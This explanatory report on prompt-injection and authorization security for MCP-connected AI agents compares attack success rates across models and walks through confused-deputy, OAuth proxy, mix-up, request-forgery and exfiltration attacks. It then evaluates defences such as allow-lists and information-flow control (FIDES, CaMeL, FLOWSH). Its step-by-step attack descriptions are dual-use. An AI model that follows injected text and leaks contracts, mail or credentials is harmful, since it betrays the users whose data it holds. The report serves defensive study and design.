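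The most detailed recent figures come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It includes a benchmark of fixed attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, which chose 1,804 attacks that worked on several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The attacks come from public competitions like the one described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two government testing bodies.

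*FrontierBreach*, a second test, uses longer office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its maker, the security company PromptArmor, models the attacks on ones its own researchers have found. The company also advertises the benchmark's high success rates, so it has an interest in attacks that work.

| Model | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | PromptArmor, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
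| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% (probably) | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 91.4% |

The 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd. The article also gives 4.8% for Opus 5, which matches Anthropic's figure for 15 attempts, so both numbers probably come from Gray Swan's benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of about 3% for another OpenAI model, but without the number of attempts, this can't be compared with the figures in the table.

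The two tests rank the models differently. Opus 5 does better than GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks and slightly worse on PromptArmor's, where the margins of error overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over both Claude models is larger than the margins of error, but it comes from one company's test. The gap between the best models and the worst is much clearer. Anthropic reports that, for most models from other developers, between 24% and 53% of Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts.

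For tool use, the category closest to the developer's errand, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% after 15 attempts. Most of the successful attacks involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. These runs had no safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection, but a classifier passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered about 23% of them.

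Low rates on fixed attacks can also go out of date. When Opus 5 was new, its rate on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. By September it was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. No one has reported that the model itself became weaker. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others. The Claude figures therefore measure how well the models resist attacks developed against other models.

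### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive tests let the attacker learn. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trial and error, on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. The older of Shade's two versions succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on. The newer one trained for longer, on more varied attacks, and succeeded far more often. The probes in the table below are filters that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. All four models in the table had reasoning on.

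| Model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

A single fixed attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.4% of cases, while a single attempt by the trained attacker succeeded in 90.9%. The scenarios differ, since the first figure also covers tool use and screens, but that cannot explain most of the gap.

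Anthropic calls the newer attacker's conditions highly permissive. The attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and risk detection with every attempt. This is a fair objection to treating 90.9% as a forecast, but it is weaker for popular MCP set-ups, because anyone can install the official GitHub server with a common host and practise in private before posting an issue. They would still have to guess what the user will ask and which other servers are connected.

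Fable 5.1's own resistance is hard to judge from this test because a classifier sent about 64% of its requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

The success rate for one attempt also doesn't predict the rate for many. VentureBeat reports that when the older Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with up to 200. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% after 20 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

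A single attack with a 0.1% chance of success is a small risk for the developer. But an attacker can post the same report on thousands of projects and needs only one agent to follow its instructions.

### Marking and filtering results

The easiest defence is to mark results as untrusted, although the model can ignore the warning. Supabase wrapped its query results in warnings against following any commands they contained, and tested these on weaker models, which are easier to deceive. It also experimented with using language models to look for dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and the company now advises customers never to connect agents directly to production data.

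Fixed attacks have low success rates against the newest models, which suggests that training has helped a good deal. The benefit may not extend to other attacks on MCP. MCPTox's test with borrowed attack texts showed that attacks in tool results and attacks in tool definitions need to be measured separately.

Filters such as Anthropic's probes add a check that does not depend on the main model's judgement. In the test with the newer attacker, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. They helped Sonnet 5 much less. VentureBeat reports that safeguards on the older Opus 4.8 cut an adaptive attacker's success rate per attempt in coding tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%.

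Invariant Labs found that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the attack on the GitHub server. A strict filter may also block honest bug reports that list steps to reproduce the problem, and attack success rates don't measure how often that happens.

### Limiting the agent after it has read untrusted text

The host can also assume that some attacks will get past the model, and restrict what the agent may do afterwards. Invariant Labs proposed a rule for GitHub that allows only one repository per session. Before each call, software checks the repository against those in earlier calls and blocks the call if it differs. In the demonstration, the agent could still have read the public issues, but its first attempt to open a private repository would have failed, however persuasive the attacker's text was. Users with legitimate reasons to work across repositories would have to start a new session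 for each one.

Supabase's read-only mode blocks a different step of the attack. According to Supabase, the server then runs queries as a database user that cannot write, and disables the other tools that make changes. The agent could still read the secret tokens, but it could not copy them into the attacker's ticket. If a mail server were also connected, the agent could send the tokens out that way instead. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

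In the example deployment, one server holds the secrets and another can send them out, so the rule has to cover all the servers. Once the issue reader has returned a report, the host could block the file server and allow mail only to the colleague the developer named. The working-hours errand would still finish in three calls, but if the report told the agent to attach a contract, the host would refuse to fetch it. The host would also have to account for what the agent had read earlier. If a contract was already in the context from a previous task, blocking the file server would come too late, and the developer would need to confirm the mail or start a new session.

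Supabase recommends a stricter design called CaMeL to anyone who runs the whole system, including the model. It uses one model to plan the task from the user's request, without reading untrusted data, and a second to read that data, without being able to call tools. For the errand, the first model would plan in advance to send the hours to the calculator and the total to the colleague, and the second would only extract the hours from the report. The report could not add a step to the plan. The design suits an errand like this one better than a request to fix whatever the report describes, where the next step depends on the untrusted text.

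Even CaMeL cannot ensure that the report is true. If the report's author claimed 400 hours instead of 40, the agent would still add up the hours correctly and send the total to the right person.

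## How can an honest server's authority be misused?

In the attacks on GitHub's and Supabase's servers, every call came from an agent with a valid login. The attackers had no such access, so they wrote text that got the agent to use its access for them. Security engineers call a program tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy, a term much older than language models.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operating system let it write to any file in that folder, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

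The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. It ran with the customer's permissions as well as its own, and its requests to open a file did not specify which to use. A check on file names would not have solved the problem, because some customers had good reasons to write to other folders and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not supply one for them.

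### The server as deputy and the model as deputy

In discussions of MCP, the "confused deputy" is sometimes a server, often a proxy that connects the host to another company's service. An attacker exploits a gap in the server's checks to use its access, and no model needs to be involved. Shen and colleagues use the term this way, and the examples in their entry all involve proxies.

Other writers use "confused deputy" to mean the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. If a line in an issue report leads the developer's agent to email a contract to a stranger, the mail server has made no mistake. The model made the error earlier, when it followed the stranger's text as if it were the developer's.

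*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition of a confused deputy attack that fits neither case exactly. The attack occurs when a user isn't permitted to use a resource but the agent is, and the agent uses it for that user. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might get everyone's salary by asking the company's agent, which has access. The stolen contract would not count under this definition, because the developer is allowed to read it. The person without permission is the report's author, who isn't a user of the agent.

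David C quotes a rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule covers the author of an issue report, and one way to apply it is to block the file server once the agent has read the report.

Limiting a login's authority helps whether the deputy is a proxy or a model. If the developer's login allowed mail only to known colleagues, neither a tricked proxy nor a tricked model could use it to write to an attacker. Identity checks and consent screens can keep an outsider from obtaining a login, but they don't stop a request caused by injected text, because that request already comes with the right login. Model training and text filters can help against injected text, but they can't stop an attack on a proxy in which no model reads anything.

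According to David C, developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model. The post warns against comparing prompt injection with older injection attacks, because the comparison might lead developers to expect a complete fix. This is right about the model itself, but a host doesn't always have to rely on the model's judgement, just as Hardy's solution didn't rely on the compiler's. For example, a host can allow mail only to the colleague the developer named, so that the model doesn't choose the recipient.

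### Tokens, client identifiers and consent

OAuth is the web's usual system for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server checks the user's login and issues an access token, a string that the program attaches to its requests. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has the MCP client obtain the token and the MCP server check it. Authorization is optional, and these rules apply only to servers the client reaches over the web. Local servers, such as the calculator, take any credentials they need from their settings.

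If the mail server uses OAuth, the developer connects to it like this:

1. The host opens the authorization server's login page in a browser. The request includes a client identifier, which shows what program wants access, and a redirect address, where the browser should deliver the answer.
2. The developer logs in and approves the request on a consent screen.
3. The authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a temporary authorization code.
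4. The host exchanges the code for an access token.

An attacker who intercepts the code might be able to exchange it before the host does. A safeguard called PKCE prevents this with a one-time secret. The host sends a fingerprint of the secret in step 1 and the secret itself in step 4, so the code is useless without the secret. PKCE doesn't help if the attacker started the login, because the attacker then knows the secret.

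The host also needs a client identifier. With dynamic client registration, a program can get one automatically by sending its name and redirect address to the authorization server. This suits MCP, where a host may connect to servers whose makers have never heard of it, but it also lets attackers register.

### The proxy attack

The mail server in the example belongs to the mail provider. Suppose the developer had instead chosen another company's server, which reaches the mailbox through the provider's ordinary interface. This server is a proxy. It issues its own tokens to hosts and is itself a client of the mail provider.

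According to Model Context Protocol's security guidance, an attacker can exploit such a proxy if four conditions hold at once:

- The proxy uses the same client identifier with the mail provider for all its users and their hosts.
- It lets new clients register dynamically.
- The mail provider remembers the user's consent with a cookie, a small record in the browser.
- The proxy does not ask for the user's consent to each new client before it contacts the provider.

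The attack then works as follows:

1. The developer connects the host to the proxy and approves access on the mail provider's consent screen. The provider sets a cookie that records consent for the proxy's identifier.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, with a redirect address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a login for the new client.
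4. The developer clicks it, and the proxy forwards the request to the mail provider under its usual identifier.
5. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The proxy sends its own authorization code to the attacker's redirect address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the mailbox through the proxy as the developer.

The developer had agreed to access for their own host, but the proxy used that agreement for the attacker's client. The proxy can tell the two clients apart because it gave each its own identifier, but the mail provider cannot because it receives both requests under a single identifier.

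The guidance therefore requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before step 4. The attacker's client would not be on the list, so the developer would see a page showing the client's name, the access it requests and its redirect address. The attack would fail unless the developer approved. The proxy must also reject any redirect address that differs from the registered one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the final July specification, requires proxies with a shared identifier to obtain consent for each dynamically registered client.

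The attacker chooses the client's name, so the redirect address is the more useful warning. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 72 did not show users this address. They did not count how many servers met all four conditions, but 81 of the 119 were proxies to other services. Seven of these proxies had a related flaw, which was that they sent the final redirect address through the user's browser, as part of the login request, without protecting it from changes. An attacker could replace the address, send the altered link to a victim and receive the victim's code. One of the seven managed databases.

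### Tokens meant for another service

A proxy could avoid much of this work by accepting the mail provider's own token from the host and passing it on. This is called token passthrough, and the specification forbids it. The proxy could not tell whether the provider had issued the token for this use. It might, for example, accept a token stolen from the developer's calendar app and give the attacker access to the provider's services. The provider's logs could also show the wrong program as the source of the requests, making the theft harder to investigate.

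The host must name the server it wants to use when it asks for a token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. This second step is called an audience check. To contact the mail provider, the proxy must use a separate token that the provider's authorization server issued to it. If a hostile server received a token from the developer's host, it could not use it at the mail server, which would reject a token issued for a different server.

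Audience checks depend partly on the authorization server. Hosts have to name the intended server in every request, but according to the Model Context Protocol, tokens are bound to an audience only if the authorization server supports this. The check also wouldn't stop the proxy attack, because the attacker's token is intended for the proxy.

### State handles after the end of sessions

The stateless protocol has no session numbers, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now creates an identifier for it, called a handle. The tool returns the handle, and the model includes it as an argument in later calls. Model Context Protocol's notes on the release candidate present this as an advantage, because the model can combine handles from different tools. But unlike session numbers, handles are in the model's context, alongside any injected text.

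Suppose the mail server gives each saved draft a handle. If it treats the handle as proof of ownership, anyone who guesses or steals one can open the draft. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that an attacker could use prompt injection to read a handle or to plant one. The attacker might put the handle of their own draft in an issue report, with instructions to save a contract in that draft.

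A handle obtained in this way is a valid credential, as Kale calls it, only if the server does not check who owns it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance forbids servers from treating a handle as authentication. It recommends that they store each handle with the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and reject it when anyone else presents it. This check would stop the attacker from opening the developer's draft and the developer's agent from writing to the attacker's draft. Injected text could still get the agent to add a recipient to the developer's own draft. A server without a login cannot make this check, because it has no verified identity to store.

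### Requests to internal addresses

A server's position in a network also gives it authority, because a program inside a company's network can often reach services that outsiders cannot. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send a request to one of these services. If the issue reader ran in a data centre and could open links in reports, a hostile report might lead the model to pass the server an internal address. On a cloud machine, one such address can return the machine's credentials. The attack would involve both kinds of confused deputy, since the model would follow the stranger's text and the server would use its own network access to fetch the page.

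A filter that blocks known internal addresses is easy to get around. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes how a domain name can resolve to a public address during the check and an internal one when the server connects. A permitted site can also redirect the server to an internal address. Syed recommends checking the IP address at the moment of connection and again after every redirect. The operating system or container should also restrict outgoing connections, in case the server's own check fails.

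Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed this type of flaw in their MCP servers. Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found all five flaws.

The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 cleaned up the values that users supplied, but neither restricted redirects nor checked the final address. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (31 July 2026) notes that a malicious prompt in data could trigger the flaw, so an attacker might not need direct access to the server. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against domain names that change the address they point to.

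The details of the other four cases come from Syed's own account, as Stanciuc reports it. JPMorgan's server had one tool that fetched pages only from approved domains and another that fetched any address it was given. The bank had copied the component from an Amazon Web Services project that did not fetch addresses supplied by callers, so a later change introduced the flaw. Syed also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved problems.

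Syed had argued in May that the problem was structural, so unrelated teams would make the same mistake. The five cases support this, but a researcher who was looking for the flaw found them, so they don't show how common it is. The June draft goes further and describes "protocol pivoting", in which an agent that has followed injected text passes a task to a second agent, which trusts the first and acts in its name. The October fixes are not evidence for protocol pivoting.

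The attack can also run in the other direction, from a hostile server to the host. When a host first connects without a token, the server replies with a web address where the host can find out how to log in. According to *MCP Security Research*, a researcher's blog, the official Python and TypeScript kits fetched this address without checking where it led, and the flaw affected Claude Desktop and Claude Code. A hostile server could make the host contact a private service on the developer's network, though the attacker would not see the reply. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Like the flaw in mcp-remote, the attack needs no model. The official guidance recommends, but does not require, that hosts block private addresses during login.

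### Which authorization server sent the code?

A host that connects to many MCP servers may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. In a mix-up attack, the host sends the attacker an authorization code issued by an honest authorization server.

Suppose the developer adds a new remote server whose authorization server is hostile. When the host opens the login page, the attacker redirects the browser to the mail provider's genuine login page. The developer approves the request, and the mail provider returns a code. The host is still logging in with the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code there for exchange. PKCE doesn't help, because the host sends the one-time secret along with the code.

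The July 2026 specification addresses this with the issuer, an identifier for the authorization server. The host records the issuer it expects before it opens the browser. If the response includes an issuer, the host must check that it matches the expected one before sending the code anywhere. In the example, the host would expect the attacker's identifier, receive the mail provider's instead, and stop.

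The final text leaves part of the hole open, although the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement presents this change as closing it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that hosts must check an issuer if one is present, but authorization servers only "should" include one. A host must reject a response without an issuer only if the authorization server advertised that it would send one. In a mix-up attack, the host relies on the attacker's advertisement, which the attacker can leave out. The developer is therefore protected only if the mail provider's authorization server includes its issuer in the response. A future version of the specification will probably require servers to do so.

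A second change concerns the credentials that some hosts receive when they register with an authorization server. An MCP server can switch to a different authorization server, and a host that reused its old credentials there might give them to an attacker. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires hosts to record which issuer supplied their credentials, never use them with another issuer, and register again after a switch.

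The specification also deprecates dynamic registration. The preferred replacement uses a web address as the client identifier. The host's maker publishes a document at that address with the host's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the authorization server checks each login request against it. An attacker who uses a well-known host's identifier therefore cannot redirect the login to their own website. They can still publish a document for their own client, or try to intercept an authorization code that the browser delivers to a program on the user's computer. Authorization servers also have to fetch documents from addresses that strangers supply, which gives attackers another way to attempt request forgery.

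Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that these authorization changes are all established OAuth practice. Their main benefit is to turn what careful developers already did into explicit rules. Dynamic registration will remain available for at least a year to support older systems, so the conditions for the proxy attack still exist.

### How many servers check who is calling?

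Zhou and colleagues ran the largest survey of logins on remote servers. They used two search engines that index internet-connected machines and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 as live. A manual check of 100 of the confirmed servers found one mistake.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
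| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The 40.55% reflects how many servers were open more than how much data was stolen. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations that held nothing sensitive. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines could not reach servers on private networks, so the share of open servers among all MCP servers may be quite different.

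*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers had no OAuth, though some of them authenticated with fixed tokens or API keys instead. Zhou and colleagues put the comparable figure at 69.55%. Fixed tokens can be weak protection, and some in the audit were predictable or empty. In a larger group of 640 servers, the audit found 687 tools that appeared to offer command execution without any login. Anyone who could reach such a tool could run commands on the machine directly, without a confused-deputy attack.

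OAuth did not guarantee a secure login either. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw:

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone could register a client with any redirect address | 114 |
| The server accepted logins without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page did not show the redirect address | 72 |
| The server accepted a redirect address other than the registered one | 28 |
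| The server accepted a client identifier that nobody had registered | 12 |
| A proxy used PKCE with the host but not with the service behind it | 12 |
| A proxy accepted an altered redirect address inside the login request | 7 |
| A code worked more than once | 6 |
| A value that protects against forged logins was missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325. The sample is also skewed towards weaker servers, because it includes only those with dynamic registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers advertised, and leaves out 316 that had strict company access controls. The 114 servers with open registration are therefore weak evidence about OAuth servers in general.

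Several of the flaws are serious mainly in combination. One server for editing documents accepted an attacker's redirect address and also allowed logins without PKCE, which ties each login code to a one-time secret. If a victim had clicked the attacker's link and approved the request, the attacker would have received a code that worked without the secret and could have used it to access the victim's account.

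## How does stolen data leave, and can it be stopped there?

An attacker who can only put text in front of the model must also get the data, such as a contract in the model's context, sent out to them. This transfer is called exfiltration. Tool poisoning, tool shadowing, rug pulls and tool-result injection can all end in it, so a defence that blocks it limits the damage from all four, even after the model has obeyed the hostile text. An attacker who obtains a login to the developer's mailbox can skip this step, because they can read the mail without the agent.

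Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely. The possible damage grows with every system the agent can reach, but blocking the routes by which data can leave reduces it.

### The exits

In an MCP deployment, data can leave in four main ways:

- The model can put it in an argument to a hostile tool, as it did with the "sidenote" in Invariant Labs' calculator.
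- The model can use an honest tool that sends or publishes, such as the mail server, or the GitHub server that posted private details in a public pull request.
- The model can write a web address that contains the data. If the address belongs to an image, the host sends the data when it loads the image. If it is a link, the data leaves when the user clicks.
- An agent that can run code or control a browser can contact the attacker's website directly. Willison describes an attack by PromptArmor on Google's Antigravity editor, in which hidden text on a web page led the Gemini model to collect credentials and have a browser agent open a malicious site.

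A request to read a web page can carry data out, as can the arguments of a read-only tool. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) treats every web request as a possible transfer, since the receiving server can store whatever the address contains. The paper cites a case in which OpenAI agents that were only allowed to read the web wrote to a public wiki.

### Three conditions for theft

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can control, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three should prevent the theft. In the example deployment, that seems to mean disconnecting the file server, the issue reader or the mail server, but the conditions are spread more widely than that:

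| Server | Private data | Attacker's text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | Yes, old mail | Yes, anyone can send the developer mail | Yes |
| File server | Yes | Only if an outsider wrote one of the documents | No |
| Issue reader | No | Yes | Only if it can open links or post replies |
| Calculator | No | Yes, in its definition or answers | Yes, if it can reach the internet |

The mail server meets all three conditions by itself. Without the file server, an attacker could still steal mail. Without the issue reader, they could send their instructions by email. Without the sending tool, data could still leave through the calculator's arguments or an image.

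For the working-hours errand, private data is the easiest condition to remove. The agent must read a stranger's report and send an email, but it doesn't need the documents or old mail. The host could start a new session, disconnect the file server and offer only the mail server's sending tool. The context would then contain little worth stealing. The same approach protects credentials. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that credentials which never enter a sandbox cannot leave it, regardless of who or what causes the failure.

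Companies more often remove the route by which stolen data leaves. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of vulnerability and notes that their makers fixed almost all of them quickly, usually this way. But a company can do this only in its own product, and MCP encourages users to combine tools from many makers. Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

### Why an allow-list misses an approved service

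A network allow-list names the addresses a program may contact. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, commands reach the internet through a proxy that checks the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic, according to the documentation.

Limiting the agent to an allow-list of sites works well against an attacker who needs the data to reach their own server. Kim and colleagues tested an allow-list sandbox based on Claude Code's settings, and no attempt to send data to an attacker's server succeeded. But the agent completed only 76.5% of ordinary office tasks in that sandbox, compared with 94.1% without restrictions, mainly because some tasks needed sites that were not on the list.

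An allow-list fails when the attacker can collect the data at an approved address. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of its office agent Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this. Cowork's allow-list included Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude. As Willison explains, the attack gave the agent the attacker's API key, which the agent used to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the address was approved.

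The attack needed no human approval at any step. PromptArmor first ran it on Anthropic's weakest model, but it also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

The proxy could have stopped the upload only by checking whose account was receiving the files. The same problem arises with any service where strangers can have accounts. In the example deployment, an allow-list would have to include the mail provider, and it would then allow messages to the attacker as well as to the colleague, because the recipient is inside the request. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed list is either insecure or too restrictive, since the safety of a request depends on what it contains.

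### Labels, and the check before each call

Information-flow control tracks the data rather than the address it is sent to. The system labels each piece of data by source and secrecy, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and blocks any action whose labels break a fixed rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Microsoft, applies this to agents in a system called FIDES.

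Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label is "public" or "private", or, more precisely, the set of people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the most restrictive combination of the labels. If any part is untrusted, so is the result. For readers, the system takes the intersection of the sets. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

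{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}

It is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so the basic version assumes they all did. The whole context has one running label, and each output inherits that label.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two rules:

- Integrity: a consequential action, such as sending mail or deleting a file, may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted.
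- Confidentiality: data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

A strict policy requires both conditions. A looser one allows a call that meets either, so the developer can deliberately send a private contract to a new client as long as no untrusted text has entered the context.

In the example deployment, a hostile issue report might tell the agent to mail a contract to a stranger:

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
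|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the total hours | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The issue reader returns the report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The model obeys the report and fetches a contract | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The model tries to mail the contract to the stranger | – | The host blocks the call |

The host allows the agent to read the contract, because reading alone reveals nothing to outsiders. The email breaks both rules, however persuasive the report was, because an untrusted report influenced it and the stranger is not among the contract's permitted readers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes almost the same case, in which a secret settings file would leak through a public comment. There, the user is asked to approve or reject the blocked call.

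If the model ignored the hostile instructions and never opened the contract, the looser policy would allow the email with the total, because the context would contain only public data. The strict policy would block it, because the context would be untrusted. If the developer had asked the agent to consult the contract, even a harmless email to the colleague might be blocked, because the label covers the whole context.

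The rules also catch leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's mail. Priya sends Alex unreleased sales figures, and Marco writes to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval.

### How FIDES and CaMeL hide untrusted text

In the basic version, one stranger's report can block much of the agent's later work. FIDES reduces this problem by storing data in a variable when the data's label is more restrictive than the context's. The main model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool or to a quarantined model. The quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into a new variable.

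For the errand, FIDES would store the report in a variable, and the quarantined model would extract the hours. The main model would pass the hours to the calculator and the total to the mail server without seeing either. Its context would stay trusted, so the report could not influence the choice of tool or recipient. The total would still be untrusted, but a policy can allow an untrusted message body if the recipient is trusted.

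Variables are not enough when the next step depends on the hidden data. If the developer asks the agent to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting, the main model needs some information from the email. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so the email's author can influence only that one bit. A policy may allow this risk, but Costa and colleagues did not test this restriction.

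CaMeL, the two-model design that Supabase recommends, sets the plan earlier. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in 2025. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the main model writes its plan as a program, and the software that runs the program tracks the labels of all values and checks the policy.

In CaMeL, the main model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed full descriptions of every tool's output format to perform reasonably, and that two common benchmarks lacked them. Someone has to write these descriptions once for each tool, on every server a user connects.

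### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with the model GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables cut this to 21, and turning on the policy checks cut it to zero. The checks also stopped every attack against a basic agent without variables, so the main benefit of the variables was to let the agent finish more work:

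| Kind of task | No defence | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks, but the average in this table falls from about 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES. Some of that loss is intentional, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew to 16%.

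*SecureClaw* (2026) separately tested CaMeL and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. That figure may be too low, because the test used an adapted version of CaMeL and *SecureClaw* presents a rival system, which completed 59. But Garby and colleagues also found that turning on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. These results can't be used to rank CaMeL against FIDES, because the test set-ups differed.

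Both systems also use more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on a typical AgentDojo task. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 such tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

### Newer designs

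FLOWSH, Kim and colleagues' system, extends information-flow control to the command line, where one command can open many files and contact many sites. It records which files a command opens and adds their labels to the command's own. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the check. It checks web requests before they leave, because they can't be recalled once sent.

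The tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once it has read the hostile text. The table shows results for office tasks:

| | Successful attacks, no approvals | Tasks completed, no approvals | Tasks completed, with approvals | Requests per completed task, with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
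| Allow-list sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

The figures with approvals assume an ideal user who rejects every attack and accepts everything else. A real user would make mistakes, although fewer approval requests should make it easier to read each one carefully.

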